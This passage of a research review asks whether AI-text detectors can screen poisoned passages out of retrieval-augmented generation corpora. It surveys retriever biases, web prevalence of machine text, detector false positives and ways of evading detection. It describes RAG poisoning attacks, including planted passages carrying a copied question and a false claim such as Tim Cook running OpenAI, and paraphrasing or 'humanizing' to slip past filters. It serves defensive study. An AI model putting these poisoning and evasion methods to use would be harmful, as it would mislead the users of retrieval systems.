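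Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* that BM25 has no built-in preference for human or machine-written text. They had a model rewrite human documents from eight collections without changing the meaning, then had BM25 rank both versions together. When people had written the questions, BM25 favoured the human documents in all eight collections, because people who write questions and people who write documents tend to choose similar words. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, this advantage shrank in every collection and reversed in some. Retrieval systems increasingly have a model rephrase the question before searching, which would help machine-written passages, whether planted or not.

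Neural retrievers, which compare vectors instead of words, have a reputation for preferring machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original finding and traced it to training. They tested the retriever Contriever on a set of scientific claims, using human-written passages and Llama 2 rewrites of them. Before training on labelled examples, Contriever ranked the relevant human passage first for 27.7% of claims and the rewrite first for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a standard source of examples for retrievers, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Training on human passages from Natural Questions instead shifted it strongly towards human text.

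Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained on passages labelled as relevant favoured machine-written text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairs, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Results for the other eight were mixed.

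Their explanation starts with the training data. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more fluent and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will therefore score machine-written text higher, even if its training data contained none.

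Studies agree less about how much of this is due to perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the same documents with more or less randomness. The more predictable versions received higher relevance scores on average, and a statistical analysis designed to separate predictability from meaning found a significant effect in 10 of 18 tests. But when Xion and Nejdl compared individual pairs, using each retriever's own measure of predictability, the more predictable passage won only about half the time. Huang, Bi and colleagues found a real but tiny correlation between perplexity and score, of about −0.02 to −0.03. Perplexity is probably one of several factors, and a minor one for any single passage.

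Such a preference makes flags less informative for finding poison, because it raises the machine-written share of clean passages in the results. If that share were 81%, as in Yu and colleagues' results with BM25, the likelihood ratio of a flag could not exceed 1.24. In their audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos found a far lower share among the sources that real search engines cited.

### Does the answering model care who wrote a passage?

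Once a passage is in the prompt, its accuracy seems to matter more than its author. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation (2024)* reports that models which favour their own writing when grading texts do so very little when answering from passages, and choose factual passages over their own. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines (2026)* describes earlier findings as mixed, including one that models favour generated text even when it is wrong. It also compares ways of condensing the same retrieved documents, some with a language model and some without. When the methods kept equal amounts of the material needed for the answer, answer accuracy differed by one or two points.

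Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found an exception for text that contains the model's own answer. They asked a model questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are, and gave it the web pages that ChatGPT had cited for those questions. They then had the model expand one of its replies into an article and replaced one of the pages with it. The model cited 7.4% of the human-written pages, 9.4% of the pages that a detector classed as machine-written, and 38.9% of the articles made from its own replies. After they controlled for quality, machine authorship made no difference to the citation rate, but being made from the model's own reply raised it by 26 percentage points.

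Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model responds to familiar content or to familiar style. The difference matters for poisoning because a planted passage argues for an answer the model would not otherwise give. A preference for familiar content therefore wouldn't help the attacker, but a preference for familiar style would if the attacker wrote the passage with the same model that the target system uses.

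Replacing a single article could be enough to make the replies more uniform. Among questions that ask for a comparison, the share whose ten replies all named exactly the same items rose from about 3% to 23% after one replacement. Druck and Smith discuss filtering out machine-written pages as a remedy but don't test it, and they point out that even a few missed pages could cause trouble. A detector would also miss an article by a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes up its list by hand.

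## How often legitimate web pages are flagged

An operator who discards every flagged page as poisoned will lose legitimate machine-written pages and human-written pages that the detector misjudged. Surveys of the web show how common legitimate machine-written pages have become, and tests on text written before ChatGPT show how often detectors misjudge human writing.

### Four surveys of the web

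Three of the four surveys use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in total. They scored the pages with Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram that rates a text from 0 (all human) to 1 (all machine), and flagged those scoring 0.2 or more.

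Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran the same free detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 2019 to August 2026, and also ran Binoculars on pages containing English. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, so their results estimate how many pages a machine wrote or edited, while Bestvater and colleagues report how many pages the detector flagged.

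For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) took one English page per website from the Internet Archive, in the earliest copy it holds, for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through a commercial version of Pangram. The fourth survey, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, is by Graphite, a marketing agency, and covers 55,400 English articles with publication dates between 2020 and March 2026. Graphite counted an article as machine-written if most of its text was, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks).

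| What the survey counted | Date | Share machine-written or machine-edited |
|---|---|---|
| English pages of any age, as flagged | July 2026 | 10% |
| English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, as flagged | July 2026 | 35% |
| English pages of any age, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pages of any age in all languages, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| New English websites, as flagged | Mid-2025 | 35% |
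| New English articles, as flagged | Early 2026 | 50% |

The 35% figure for new websites includes pages that a person wrote with a model's help. According to Root Nation's *Is the Dead Internet Theory becoming a reality?*, a news report on the study, 17.6% of new websites in May 2025 were wholly machine-written. The distinction between assisted and wholly machine-written text is not very stable. Pangram labelled about half of the flagged websites as assisted, but found assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles.

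### Why the results range from 10% to 50%

The most obvious factor is the age of the pages. A snapshot of the web includes many pages that predate ChatGPT, so a survey of new pages will find more machine writing than a survey of all pages. But only 10% to 15% of the pages that Bestvater and colleagues sampled carry a publication date, and these are not typical of the rest. If 35% of all newer pages and 1% of older ones were flagged, an overall rate of 10% would mean that only about a quarter of the pages in the July 2026 sample were newer than ChatGPT.

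The surveys also count different things. Dolezal and colleagues give every website the same weight, whether it has one page or a million. Small sites far outnumber large ones, and Visokay and colleagues found that small sites contain more machine-written text. Graphite counts only articles and list-style posts, which leaves out pages such as product pages and timetables. The two 35% figures therefore agree partly by luck, since they describe different units of the web, 14 months apart.

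This may also explain why Graphite found a plateau and Visokay and colleagues found an acceleration. In Graphite's data, the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. In the same period, the machine-written share of all web pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. A steady share of new articles still raises the overall share as older pages disappear, and machine writing could be spreading among pages that aren't articles.

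The gap between 10% and 33% is harder to explain, because both figures describe English pages in Common Crawl in the summer of 2026 and both come mainly from Open Pangram. Part of it comes from the correction for errors. In benchmarks that the detector had not trained on, it caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages saved before 2022, almost all of which people must have written. If those rates still hold, the share of pages it flagged in August 2026 was roughly

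$$0.328 \times 0.725 + 0.672 \times 0.045 \approx 0.27$$

A gap between 27% and 10% remains. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of Common Crawl's captures. If the Pew sample contained the same proportion of such pages and the detector flagged none of them, the comparable figure would be about 16% rather than 27%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the cutoff. Bestvater and colleagues chose a cutoff to match Pangram's commercial model, and it flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

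An operator deciding whether to filter a corpus needs to know what share of pages the detector flags, whoever or whatever wrote them. The filter removes every flagged page, including those flagged by mistake, and keeps the machine-written pages that the detector misses. The uncorrected 10% therefore fairly describes how much a filter using the Pew detector would remove from a random sample of English pages, but it applies only to that detector at that cutoff. An operator who downloaded the same free model and set the cutoff as Visokay and colleagues did might remove well over twice as much.

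Even closely related detectors disagree about individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 of their pages through Pangram's commercial model, which agreed with their original detector on 96% of them. Both models leave most pages unflagged, so they would often agree by chance. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, which implies that two unrelated detectors with the same flag rates would have agreed on about 90% of the pages.

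### Where machine-written pages are most common

The flag rate depends heavily on the kind of site. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages. In 2021, before ChatGPT, all four rates were about 1% or less. The likelihood ratio of a flag cannot exceed one divided by the flag rate on clean text, so it is at most about 11 for .com pages and about 100 for .edu pages. The limit for .gov pages would be about 130, but that figure is based on about five flagged pages out of 669.

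Visokay and colleagues found the same order, but with higher rates. They estimated that machines wrote or edited 29.5% of .com pages in August 2026, compared with 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. After they adjusted for page length, language and site prominence, a gap of 19 percentage points remained between .com and .gov. A collection of official documents is therefore one of the few places where a flag could be strong evidence of poisoning, if attackers can add machine-written text there.

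The share of pages that machines wrote or edited also varies with a site's prominence. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for sites that many other well-linked sites link to. The share was 11.6% in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the Financial Times, and 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. The two lowest tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since the end of 2021.

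A flag is less informative on a bottom-tier site than on a prominent one, and an attacker's new website will usually start in the bottom tier because nobody links to it yet. Retrieving mainly from prominent sites would bring in fewer legitimate machine-written pages. Graphite reports that machine-written articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT, although Allaham and Diakopoulos found that chatbots do cite some.

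A low flag rate on non-English pages could mislead an operator. Visokay and colleagues estimate that machines wrote or edited 17% of pages with no English, about half the share for English-only pages. Open Pangram would flag only about 6% of the pages with no English, because it caught just 36% of the machine-written text in the study's non-English benchmark. A detector that misses most machine-written text will probably miss most machine-written poison too, so a flag rate of 6% rather than 27% is not good evidence that a collection is cleaner.

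### Do machine-written pages contain more false statements?

An operator might want to filter out legitimate machine-written pages if they were often wrong. To test whether they were, Dolezal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini extract up to five verifiable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each page. Fifty people recruited online searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or impossible to settle. The error rate for each month was the share of claims they marked as refuted.

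The fact-checks did not show errors increasing with machine writing, though most of the US adults whom Dolezal and colleagues surveyed expected them to. Months with a larger share of machine-written text tended to have slightly lower error rates, but the correlation (−0.19) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

The test was too small to rule out a real difference. Each of the 50 checkers handled claims from five pages, for a total of at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. If 5% of the claims on human-written pages and 10% of those on machine-written pages were false, an increase in the machine-written share from zero to 35% would raise the overall error rate only from 5% to 6.75%. With at most 38 claims a month, the expected number of false claims would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, a change too small to distinguish from random variation.

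Dolezal and colleagues compared the tone of machine-written and human-written pages directly, and found that the machine-written pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. For false statements they give only the monthly correlation, which is less informative than a direct comparison of error rates would have been. The correlation is still a reason not to assume that a machine-written page is wrong, and it fits the simulation by Yu and colleagues, in which search-optimized machine-written pages were correct more often than the originals.

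Even a clear difference in accuracy would be little evidence of planted documents. The fact-checkers would count a travel blog's mistake about a museum's opening date the same way as a page built to deceive a retrieval system.

### Human comments flagged as machine-written

Researchers can measure a detector's errors on human writing by testing it on text from before modern language models, without having to ask who wrote it. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, using comments from 2019 on YouTube videos by CNN, MSNBC and Fox News, and on three Reddit forums. GPT-2 came out in stages that year, but hardly any of the comments can have come from it, so nearly every flag is an error.

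Dutta and colleagues tested several detectors, including Binoculars. RADAR is a classifier trained in competition with a model that paraphrases text. RAIDAR asks a language model to rewrite a text and measures how much it changes, on the theory that models change machine-written text very little. Ghostbuster combines word probabilities from several weaker language models. The table gives the share of human comments from 2019 that each detector flagged. The last column is a range because they report the three news channels separately.

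| Detector | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62% | 40% | 73% | 69–70% |
| RAIDAR | 18% | 11% | 9% | 19–21% |
| Binoculars | 15% | 15% | 21% | 24–25% |
| Ghostbuster | 13% | 18% | 12% | 27–30% |

These rates are far too high for any automatic filter. Dutta and colleagues set RAIDAR and Ghostbuster to flag 1% of the human text in their original test sets, but on social media both wrongly flagged human text at roughly ten to thirty times that rate. The rates were similar for comments from 2024, when some people were certainly using chatbots. Binoculars flagged fewer r/Republican comments in 2024 than in 2019, which suggests that most of its flags had little to do with machine writing.

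Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion, but the evidence for a general political skew is mixed. RADAR flagged the Democratic forum much more often than the Republican one, and RAIDAR flagged it moderately more often. Binoculars flagged the two at practically the same rate, and Ghostbuster flagged the Republican forum more often. On YouTube, the three detectors with reported results for general comments all flagged MSNBC's commenters more often than Fox's, but by at most four percentage points, and the margins of error overlap for RADAR and RAIDAR. It seems more likely that each detector reacts to particular habits of style that are more common in some forums than in others.

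Results for minority groups are similarly uneven. RADAR and Binoculars flagged r/BlackPeopleTwitter more often than either party forum, while RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged it less often. All four detectors often flagged comments on LGBTQ+ subjects. Such errors would remove more of some people's writing than of others' from a retrieval system's corpus, without improving security.

Dutta and colleagues repeatedly took the human comments that RAIDAR misclassified most confidently and added them to its training data with the correct label. Retraining reduced its error rate on YouTube comments only a little, from 14–17% to 9–15%.

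The audit covers short, informal text and mostly older research detectors, so its rates would be a poor guide to how often a current commercial product flags encyclopedia articles. They are more relevant to systems that index forums, product reviews or support threads.

### How often Pangram misjudges human writing

Pangram's commercial detector does much better. Visokay and colleagues ran its latest version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. It flagged two, an error rate of 0.01%.

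Graphite found a rate of 1.8% for Pangram, nearly 200 times as high, on 15,700 articles dated between January 2020 and November 2022. The rate is probably higher because the articles came from a crawl in March 2026. A website can revise an old article with a language model and keep the original date, or give a new article an old date. Visokay and colleagues avoided this problem by using copies saved at the time. Copyleaks and GPTZero had similar rates in Graphite's test, 1.8% and 1.4%, as one would expect if many of the supposed errors were correct flags on revised text.

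An operator measuring a detector's error rate should use old copies of documents, because the date printed on a page is weak evidence of when its wording last changed.

Pangram provided its detector for free for all three surveys. Visokay et al. and Dolezal et al. both state that the company had no influence on their work. The low error rate also agrees with independent tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI.

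Pangram also catches most machine-written text, so its low error rate is not simply a result of flagging very little. Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and Pangram missed 0.35% of those by GPT-5, 0.35% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.5% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did worse on RAID, an older and more varied benchmark. Figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the machine-written texts there.

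On the English-only pages in August 2026, even the free detector's flags were mostly correct about authorship. It flagged an estimated 27% of pages, of which about 24 percentage points were machine-written and about three were human writing it misjudged. A more accurate detector could remove only those three points.

### People writing in a second language

The best-known warning about detectors is *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-native English Writers* (2023), in which Weixin Liang, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Most of the detectors relied on how predictable the text was, and the non-native writers' narrower vocabulary made their essays more predictable.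 When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average error rate fell to about 12%.

Those detectors are now obsolete, and the result does not hold for all of their successors. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified more than 99% of essays by non-native writers, both in their original form and after grammar correction. Binoculars corrects for how predictable a text should be, which plausibly removes much of the problem, because simple vocabulary makes a text more predictable to both of the models it uses.

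Evidence from ordinary web pages is less direct. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that contain English and another language, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages. Binoculars flagged 2.8% of the bilingual pages. Visokay and colleagues warn that a menu or footer can make a page count as bilingual, so the difference may not be due to non-native English. The mixture of languages or the layout of such pages may have caused the extra flags. Neither they nor Dutta and colleagues sorted human text by the writer's first language, so how much it affects current detectors remains uncertain.

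A filter's flags can be much less reliable on one kind of text, such as bilingual pages. About a quarter of the web pages that Visokay and colleagues considered are bilingual, and machines wrote or edited about 20% of these in August 2026. Assuming the same catch rate as before, Open Pangram would flag about 37% of bilingual pages, and roughly six in ten of those flags would fall on human writing. At the same cutoff, only about one in nine of its flags on English-only pages would be wrong.

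### Why a cutoff doesn't carry over to other text

Visokay and colleagues chose each detector's cutoff in the usual way, setting it to flag 1% of a benchmark of human-written English. They then tested these cutoffs on 1.3 million English-only web pages from before 2022, where the detectors should also have flagged about 1%.

| Human-written pages from before 2022 | Flagged by Open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
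|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 900–1,800 characters | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most prominent sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |

A detector flags text that scores past a fixed cutoff, so its false positive rate depends on the kind of human text it is given. The 1% rate was accurate for the benchmark, but web pages include menus, legal notices and stock phrases that the benchmark may have lacked. Open Pangram's false positives tended to cluster on particular websites, which suggests that the sites' templates triggered them. An operator who deletes every flagged page could therefore lose a whole legitimate source.

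The row for short pages is the most relevant to retrieval, since a 100-word passage has roughly 600 characters. At that length, Binoculars flagged 6.9% of human-written pages, about seven times the intended rate and five times its rate on long pages. In the ten-round simulation by Huang and colleagues, an off-the-shelf detector misclassified about 7% of retrieved Wikipedia passages.

Formatting can also change the scores that detectors give machine-written text. Dolezal and colleagues gave Binoculars the same GPT-4o texts twice, once as plain text and once inside a web page's HTML. It flagged all of the plain versions but only 88.6% of the HTML versions. Another detector, DivEye, gave the two versions scores that did not overlap, so a DivEye cutoff chosen on plain text would be useless on raw web pages. Pangram's scores did not change.

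Requiring two detectors to agree removes most of the errors on human text, but it also catches fewer machine-written texts. On 1.77 million pre-2022 pages containing English, Open Pangram and Binoculars made their mistakes almost independently, and both flagged only 0.3% of pages. On RAID, both flagged 58% of the machine-written texts, compared with 72% or 73% for either alone. The loss may be much greater on real web pages, since the statistical model that Visokay and colleagues fitted implies that Binoculars flagged machine-written pages hardly more often than human ones. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it casts doubt on whether a detector's benchmark results are a good guide to its performance on the current web.

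An operator can avoid some of these problems by setting the cutoff on documents from their own collection. These need to be copies saved before 2022, of the same kinds as the text to be scanned and split into passages of the same length. Setting separate cutoffs for forum posts, official documents and bilingual pages would keep most of the errors from falling on one kind of text. A website that first appeared in 2025 has no such copies, and nobody can be sure which of its pages people wrote.

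## What paraphrasing and human editing do to detection

A detector that works well on ordinary web pages can fail on reworded text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) gave an early measurement of this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a paraphrasing model called DIPPER on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels, since two translators put the same meaning into different words. They used DIPPER to reword each machine-written text once and set every detector to flag 1% of human text.

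Paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate on text by GPT-2 from 70.3% to 4.6%. The rate fell from 100% to 57% for a watermark detector, and from 14% to 1% for an early version of GPTZero. Several of these detectors caught little even before the paraphrasing. At a 1% false positive rate, DetectGPT caught none of the original text by the newer GPT-3.5.

In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) changed the generator instead of its output. They trained Llama 2 to favor whichever of its own texts a detector scored as more human. Less than a day of training cut the AUROC of a RoBERTa detector from 0.84 to 0.63, with little sign of damage to the model's general ability. When they let training change the model too much, it evaded detection by writing nonsense. The AUROC of some detectors not used in the training also fell. Originality.ai's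 dropped from 0.99 to 0.69, while DetectGPT's stayed at 0.81.

*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), a later test of the same approach, reports that the trained classifier Mage fell from catching 99% of machine-written texts to fewer than 20%, at a 5% false positive rate.

### How much current detectors lose

The detectors in the first of these studies are obsolete, but the problem remains. In *DETECTRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve detectors on text that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max wrote in eight languages. They reworded the texts automatically in four ways, including translation into another language and back. They set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of the human text in the training data.

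Their results are F1 scores averaged over the human and machine classes, which are hard to read because a detector that never flags anything still scores 33%. If the two classes are equally large, a true positive rate of $t$ and a false positive rate of $f$ give

$$F_1 = \frac{t}{1+t+f} + \frac{1-f}{3-t-f}$$

If the false positive rate stayed at 1% on the test texts, solving for $t$ with $f = 0.01$ gives the approximate catch rates in the last two columns.

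| Detector | F1, original text | F1, paraphrased | Implied catch rate, original | Implied catch rate, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (trained classifier) | 99.5 | 63.9 | 100% | 36% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (trained classifier) | 99.5 | 64.1 | 100% | 36% |
| Biscope | 83.7 | 37.6 | 69% | 4% |
| Binoculars | 59.8 | 41.1 | 30% | 8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 42.4 | 36.7 | 9% | 3% |

The two classifiers start near 100% partly because they were trained on text from the same models and subjects. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT start low partly because a single cutoff fits the mixture of languages and subjects poorly. Even so, all five detectors lose most of their initial detection rate. Spelling errors and other small disturbances barely affect the two classifiers, but they leave the other three flagging almost nothing.

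Zero-shot detectors start from higher detection rates on English text, so rewording can lower those rates more. For *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected essays, news, stories and introductions to scientific papers, all written by six models, and had people, commercial "humanizing" tools and other language models reword them. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 83% of the original texts and 30% of the reworded ones, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% and 31%.

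Commercial detectors are also vulnerable to rewording. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram missed under 3% of the abstracts a model wrote from the article alone. After a humanizing tool reworded the machine-written abstracts, detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. Pangram's low error rates on ordinary text therefore may not hold against someone trying to evade it.

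Paraphrasing weakens some detectors more than others, but F1 scores can make some detectors look more robust than they are. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2026) ran 201 machine-written texts through a paraphrasing tool and mixed them with 201 human ones. The F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.55 for Binoculars, from 0.76 to 0.66 for a RoBERTa classifier, and from 0.81 to 0.67 for a combination of methods. They conclude that the strongest detectors lose the most. But if these scores are for the machine class alone, a program that flagged all 402 texts would get 0.67, so the RoBERTa classifier and the combination may have done no better than that. The scores before paraphrasing also come from a different and much larger set of texts, and the paper doesn't report catch rates at a fixed false positive rate.

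### When people edit machine-written text

Two experiments with paid human editors reached opposite results. For *Beemo* (2024), Artemova, Lucas and colleagues had 25 native English speakers, experienced in correcting model output, revise about 2,200 texts by ten open models. The editors corrected facts, removed repetition and improved the flow. They changed about 70% of each text on average, although the guidelines recommended 20% to 40%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also edited the same texts, with prompts to make them more natural or human-like.

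The table gives the AUROC of four detectors in separating each version from human writing.

| Detector | Unedited machine text | Edited by people | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Log-likelihood (scored by Qwen2) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Mage | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Human editing weakened detection more than GPT-4o's editing did in every row, though only slightly more for the trained classifiers. Asking a chat model to make its text sound human weakened Binoculars much less than the dedicated tools did in the Triospect tests.

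In those tests, Bao and colleagues found that hand-edited texts stayed easy to detect and that commercial tools caused most of the failures. Their five editors also changed more than half of each text. But they followed a scheme that called for equal proportions of replaced words, altered sentence structures and reordered sentences, and all five were native speakers of Chinese working in English. Beemo's editors could rewrite whatever sounded wrong to them. These differences may explain the disagreement, although the two experiments also used different models and kinds of text.

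The share of a text that a person edits seems to affect detection less than one would expect. When Artemova and colleagues compared edited texts with unedited ones, most detectors did about equally well whether the editors had changed 20–40% of the text or 60–80%.

### When a model edits human text

Many clean passages are human drafts that a model has polished. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) measures how this polishing affects detection, using 936 human drafts, each of which a model edited to three different degrees. It tests how well a detector can tell these drafts from 936 fully machine-written texts when its cutoff is set to flag 5% of the drafts.

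| Share of the human draft that the model edited | AUROC | Machine-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 79% |
| 20–40% | 0.88 | 69% |
| 40–60% | 0.82 | 58% |
| 60–80% | 0.78 | 52% |

Every row uses the same machine-written texts. The catch rate falls because the edited drafts look increasingly like those texts, so the cutoff has to become stricter to leave 95% of the drafts unflagged.

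In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, Gehring and Paaßen (2025) tested four detectors on essays with eight levels of human contribution. A RoBERTa classifier distinguished student-written essays from model-written ones almost perfectly. But when a model had first rewritten the students' essays while keeping their content, none of the four detectors caught even half of the fully machine-written essays at a 5% false positive rate.

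At a fixed cutoff, the same effect leads detectors to flag human work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that a model had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and none of the originals, while GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. These flags are correct if the operator wants to know whether a model chose any of the words, but they are errors if the operator wants to know whether a model supplied the claims, since those all came from the scientists.

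*Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 documents before and after professional academic editing by people, and finds that the same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others.

Light editing by a model can cause both false positives and missed poison for a retrieval system's operator. It can make an honest article look machine-written, and the planted articles that Pan and colleagues' detector had the most trouble finding were human articles that a model had lightly revised. Pangram might well do better on those articles than a classifier from 2023 did, but if it did so by reacting to small traces of a model's editing, it would also flag the polished honest articles.

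### Which meaning of "AI-generated" detectors capture

Most benchmarks simulate mixed authorship by having a model rewrite finished human texts. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) instead recorded people as they wrote with a model. Their benchmark, AITDNA, contains 362 texts by 99 people, who wrote in an editor where they could ask one of five language models to continue or revise a passage. The editor logged every insertion, deletion and prompt, so the origin of each word is known. On average, a model wrote about half of the text, and authorship switched between person and model 23 times.

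With this record, they could label the same texts according to several definitions of "AI-generated" and score each detector against all of them.

| What counts as AI-generated | Pangram, F1 | GPTZero, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half its words from a model | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| A sentence with at least half its words from a model | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Wording that does not occur in a set of human texts | 0.74 | 0.73 |
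| A model-written sentence that answers the task or contains a key idea | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| A model-written sentence that came from any request except polishing | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The commercial detectors are good at recognizing documents and sentences worded mostly by a model, but poor at recognizing sentences whose substance came from a model. This is because the prompt leaves no trace in the finished text, and style does not distinguish a central claim from a passing remark.

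The fourth definition is the closest to what an operator would want. In a poisoned passage about OpenAI, the sentence that names Tim Cook is the one that matters. But even a detector that met this definition perfectly would also flag a model-written sentence that names Sam Altman, because both sentences answer the question.

The scores in the last two rows are a poor basis for ranking detectors. The open detector ADAL scored 0.62 and 0.57 there, well above both commercial products, by flagging practically every sentence. On whole documents, most of the eight open detectors similarly flagged nearly all the texts that were mostly human. Their cutoffs were at least partly to blame, because some of the detectors ranked the documents quite well. For example, one based on how highly a model ranks each word had an AUROC of 0.83.

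AITDNA is small, and its writers were students, researchers and crowd workers who weren't trying to deceive anyone. It is better evidence of how detectors classify clean mixed-authorship text than of how they classify poisoned text.

### Does a reworded passage still mislead?

Evading a detector is useful to an attacker only if the system still retrieves the passage and still gives the false answer.

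Recent attack research, including *MIRAGE* and the work of Hu and colleagues, has found that poisoned passages mostly still mislead the answering model after a defender rewords them. That is what one would expect, since the harm lies in the claim and a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim. (A different defence paraphrases the user's question and leaves the passages alone.)

These tests reworded passages that the system had already retrieved, so they did not measure whether reworded passages would be retrieved. Many plausibly would be, because paraphrasing preserves most of the meaning, which is what neural retrievers compare. In PoisonedRAG, a passage is retrieved mainly because of the question copied into it, so rewording the rest need not lower its rank. Rewording could have a larger effect with BM25, because it matches words.

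Heavier paraphrasing preserves less of the original meaning. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, an automatic score for similarity of meaning on GPT-3.5's text fell from about 98% at the mildest setting to 88% at the strongest. An attack can survive a good deal of drift in the rest of a passage, but it fails if the paraphrase loses the name "Tim Cook". No one has yet measured detection, retrieval and the final answer on one set of poisoned passages before and after rewording, so the claim that reworded poison both escapes detection and still works rests on separate studies of different texts.

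### What evasion costs an attacker

Bao and colleagues paid about $2,000 for 250 hand-edited texts in the Triospect benchmark, or $8 each, and about $500 for 765 texts from commercial tools, or 65 cents each. PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, so at these prices hand-editing would cost $40 for one question and $4,000 for 100 questions, while the tools would cost about $330 for 100 questions. These figures are probably too high, because the benchmark texts averaged between about 150 and 400 words, several times the length of the item about Tim Cook.

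Writing the passages by hand is affordable too. If a three-sentence passage takes ten minutes and the writer earns $20 an hour, as the editors in Beemo did, the 500 passages would take 83 hours and cost about $1,700. The attacker may not need five passages per question, since one was often enough in the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues.

A content farm, by contrast, would have to spend $800,000 to hand-edit 100,000 articles at $8 each, which would defeat the purpose of having a model write them. Most honest users of language models have no reason to hide that they used one. Evasion is therefore cheapest for the people with the most to gain from it, and a filter by authorship would tend to remove bulk content while leaving the most deliberate poison in the corpus.

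A lower catch rate reduces the likelihood ratio of a flag. In the illustrative corpus where machines wrote 35% of the clean passages, a flag is slight evidence against poisoning if the detector catches 31% of the poison, which is Fast-DetectGPT's rate on reworded text. If it catches only 4%, the ratio is 0.12, and a flagged passage is much less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one.

### How much ground detectors can recover

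Defenders respond that detectors can learn to recognize paraphrases, that evasion takes effort and often goes wrong, and that many attackers will not bother.

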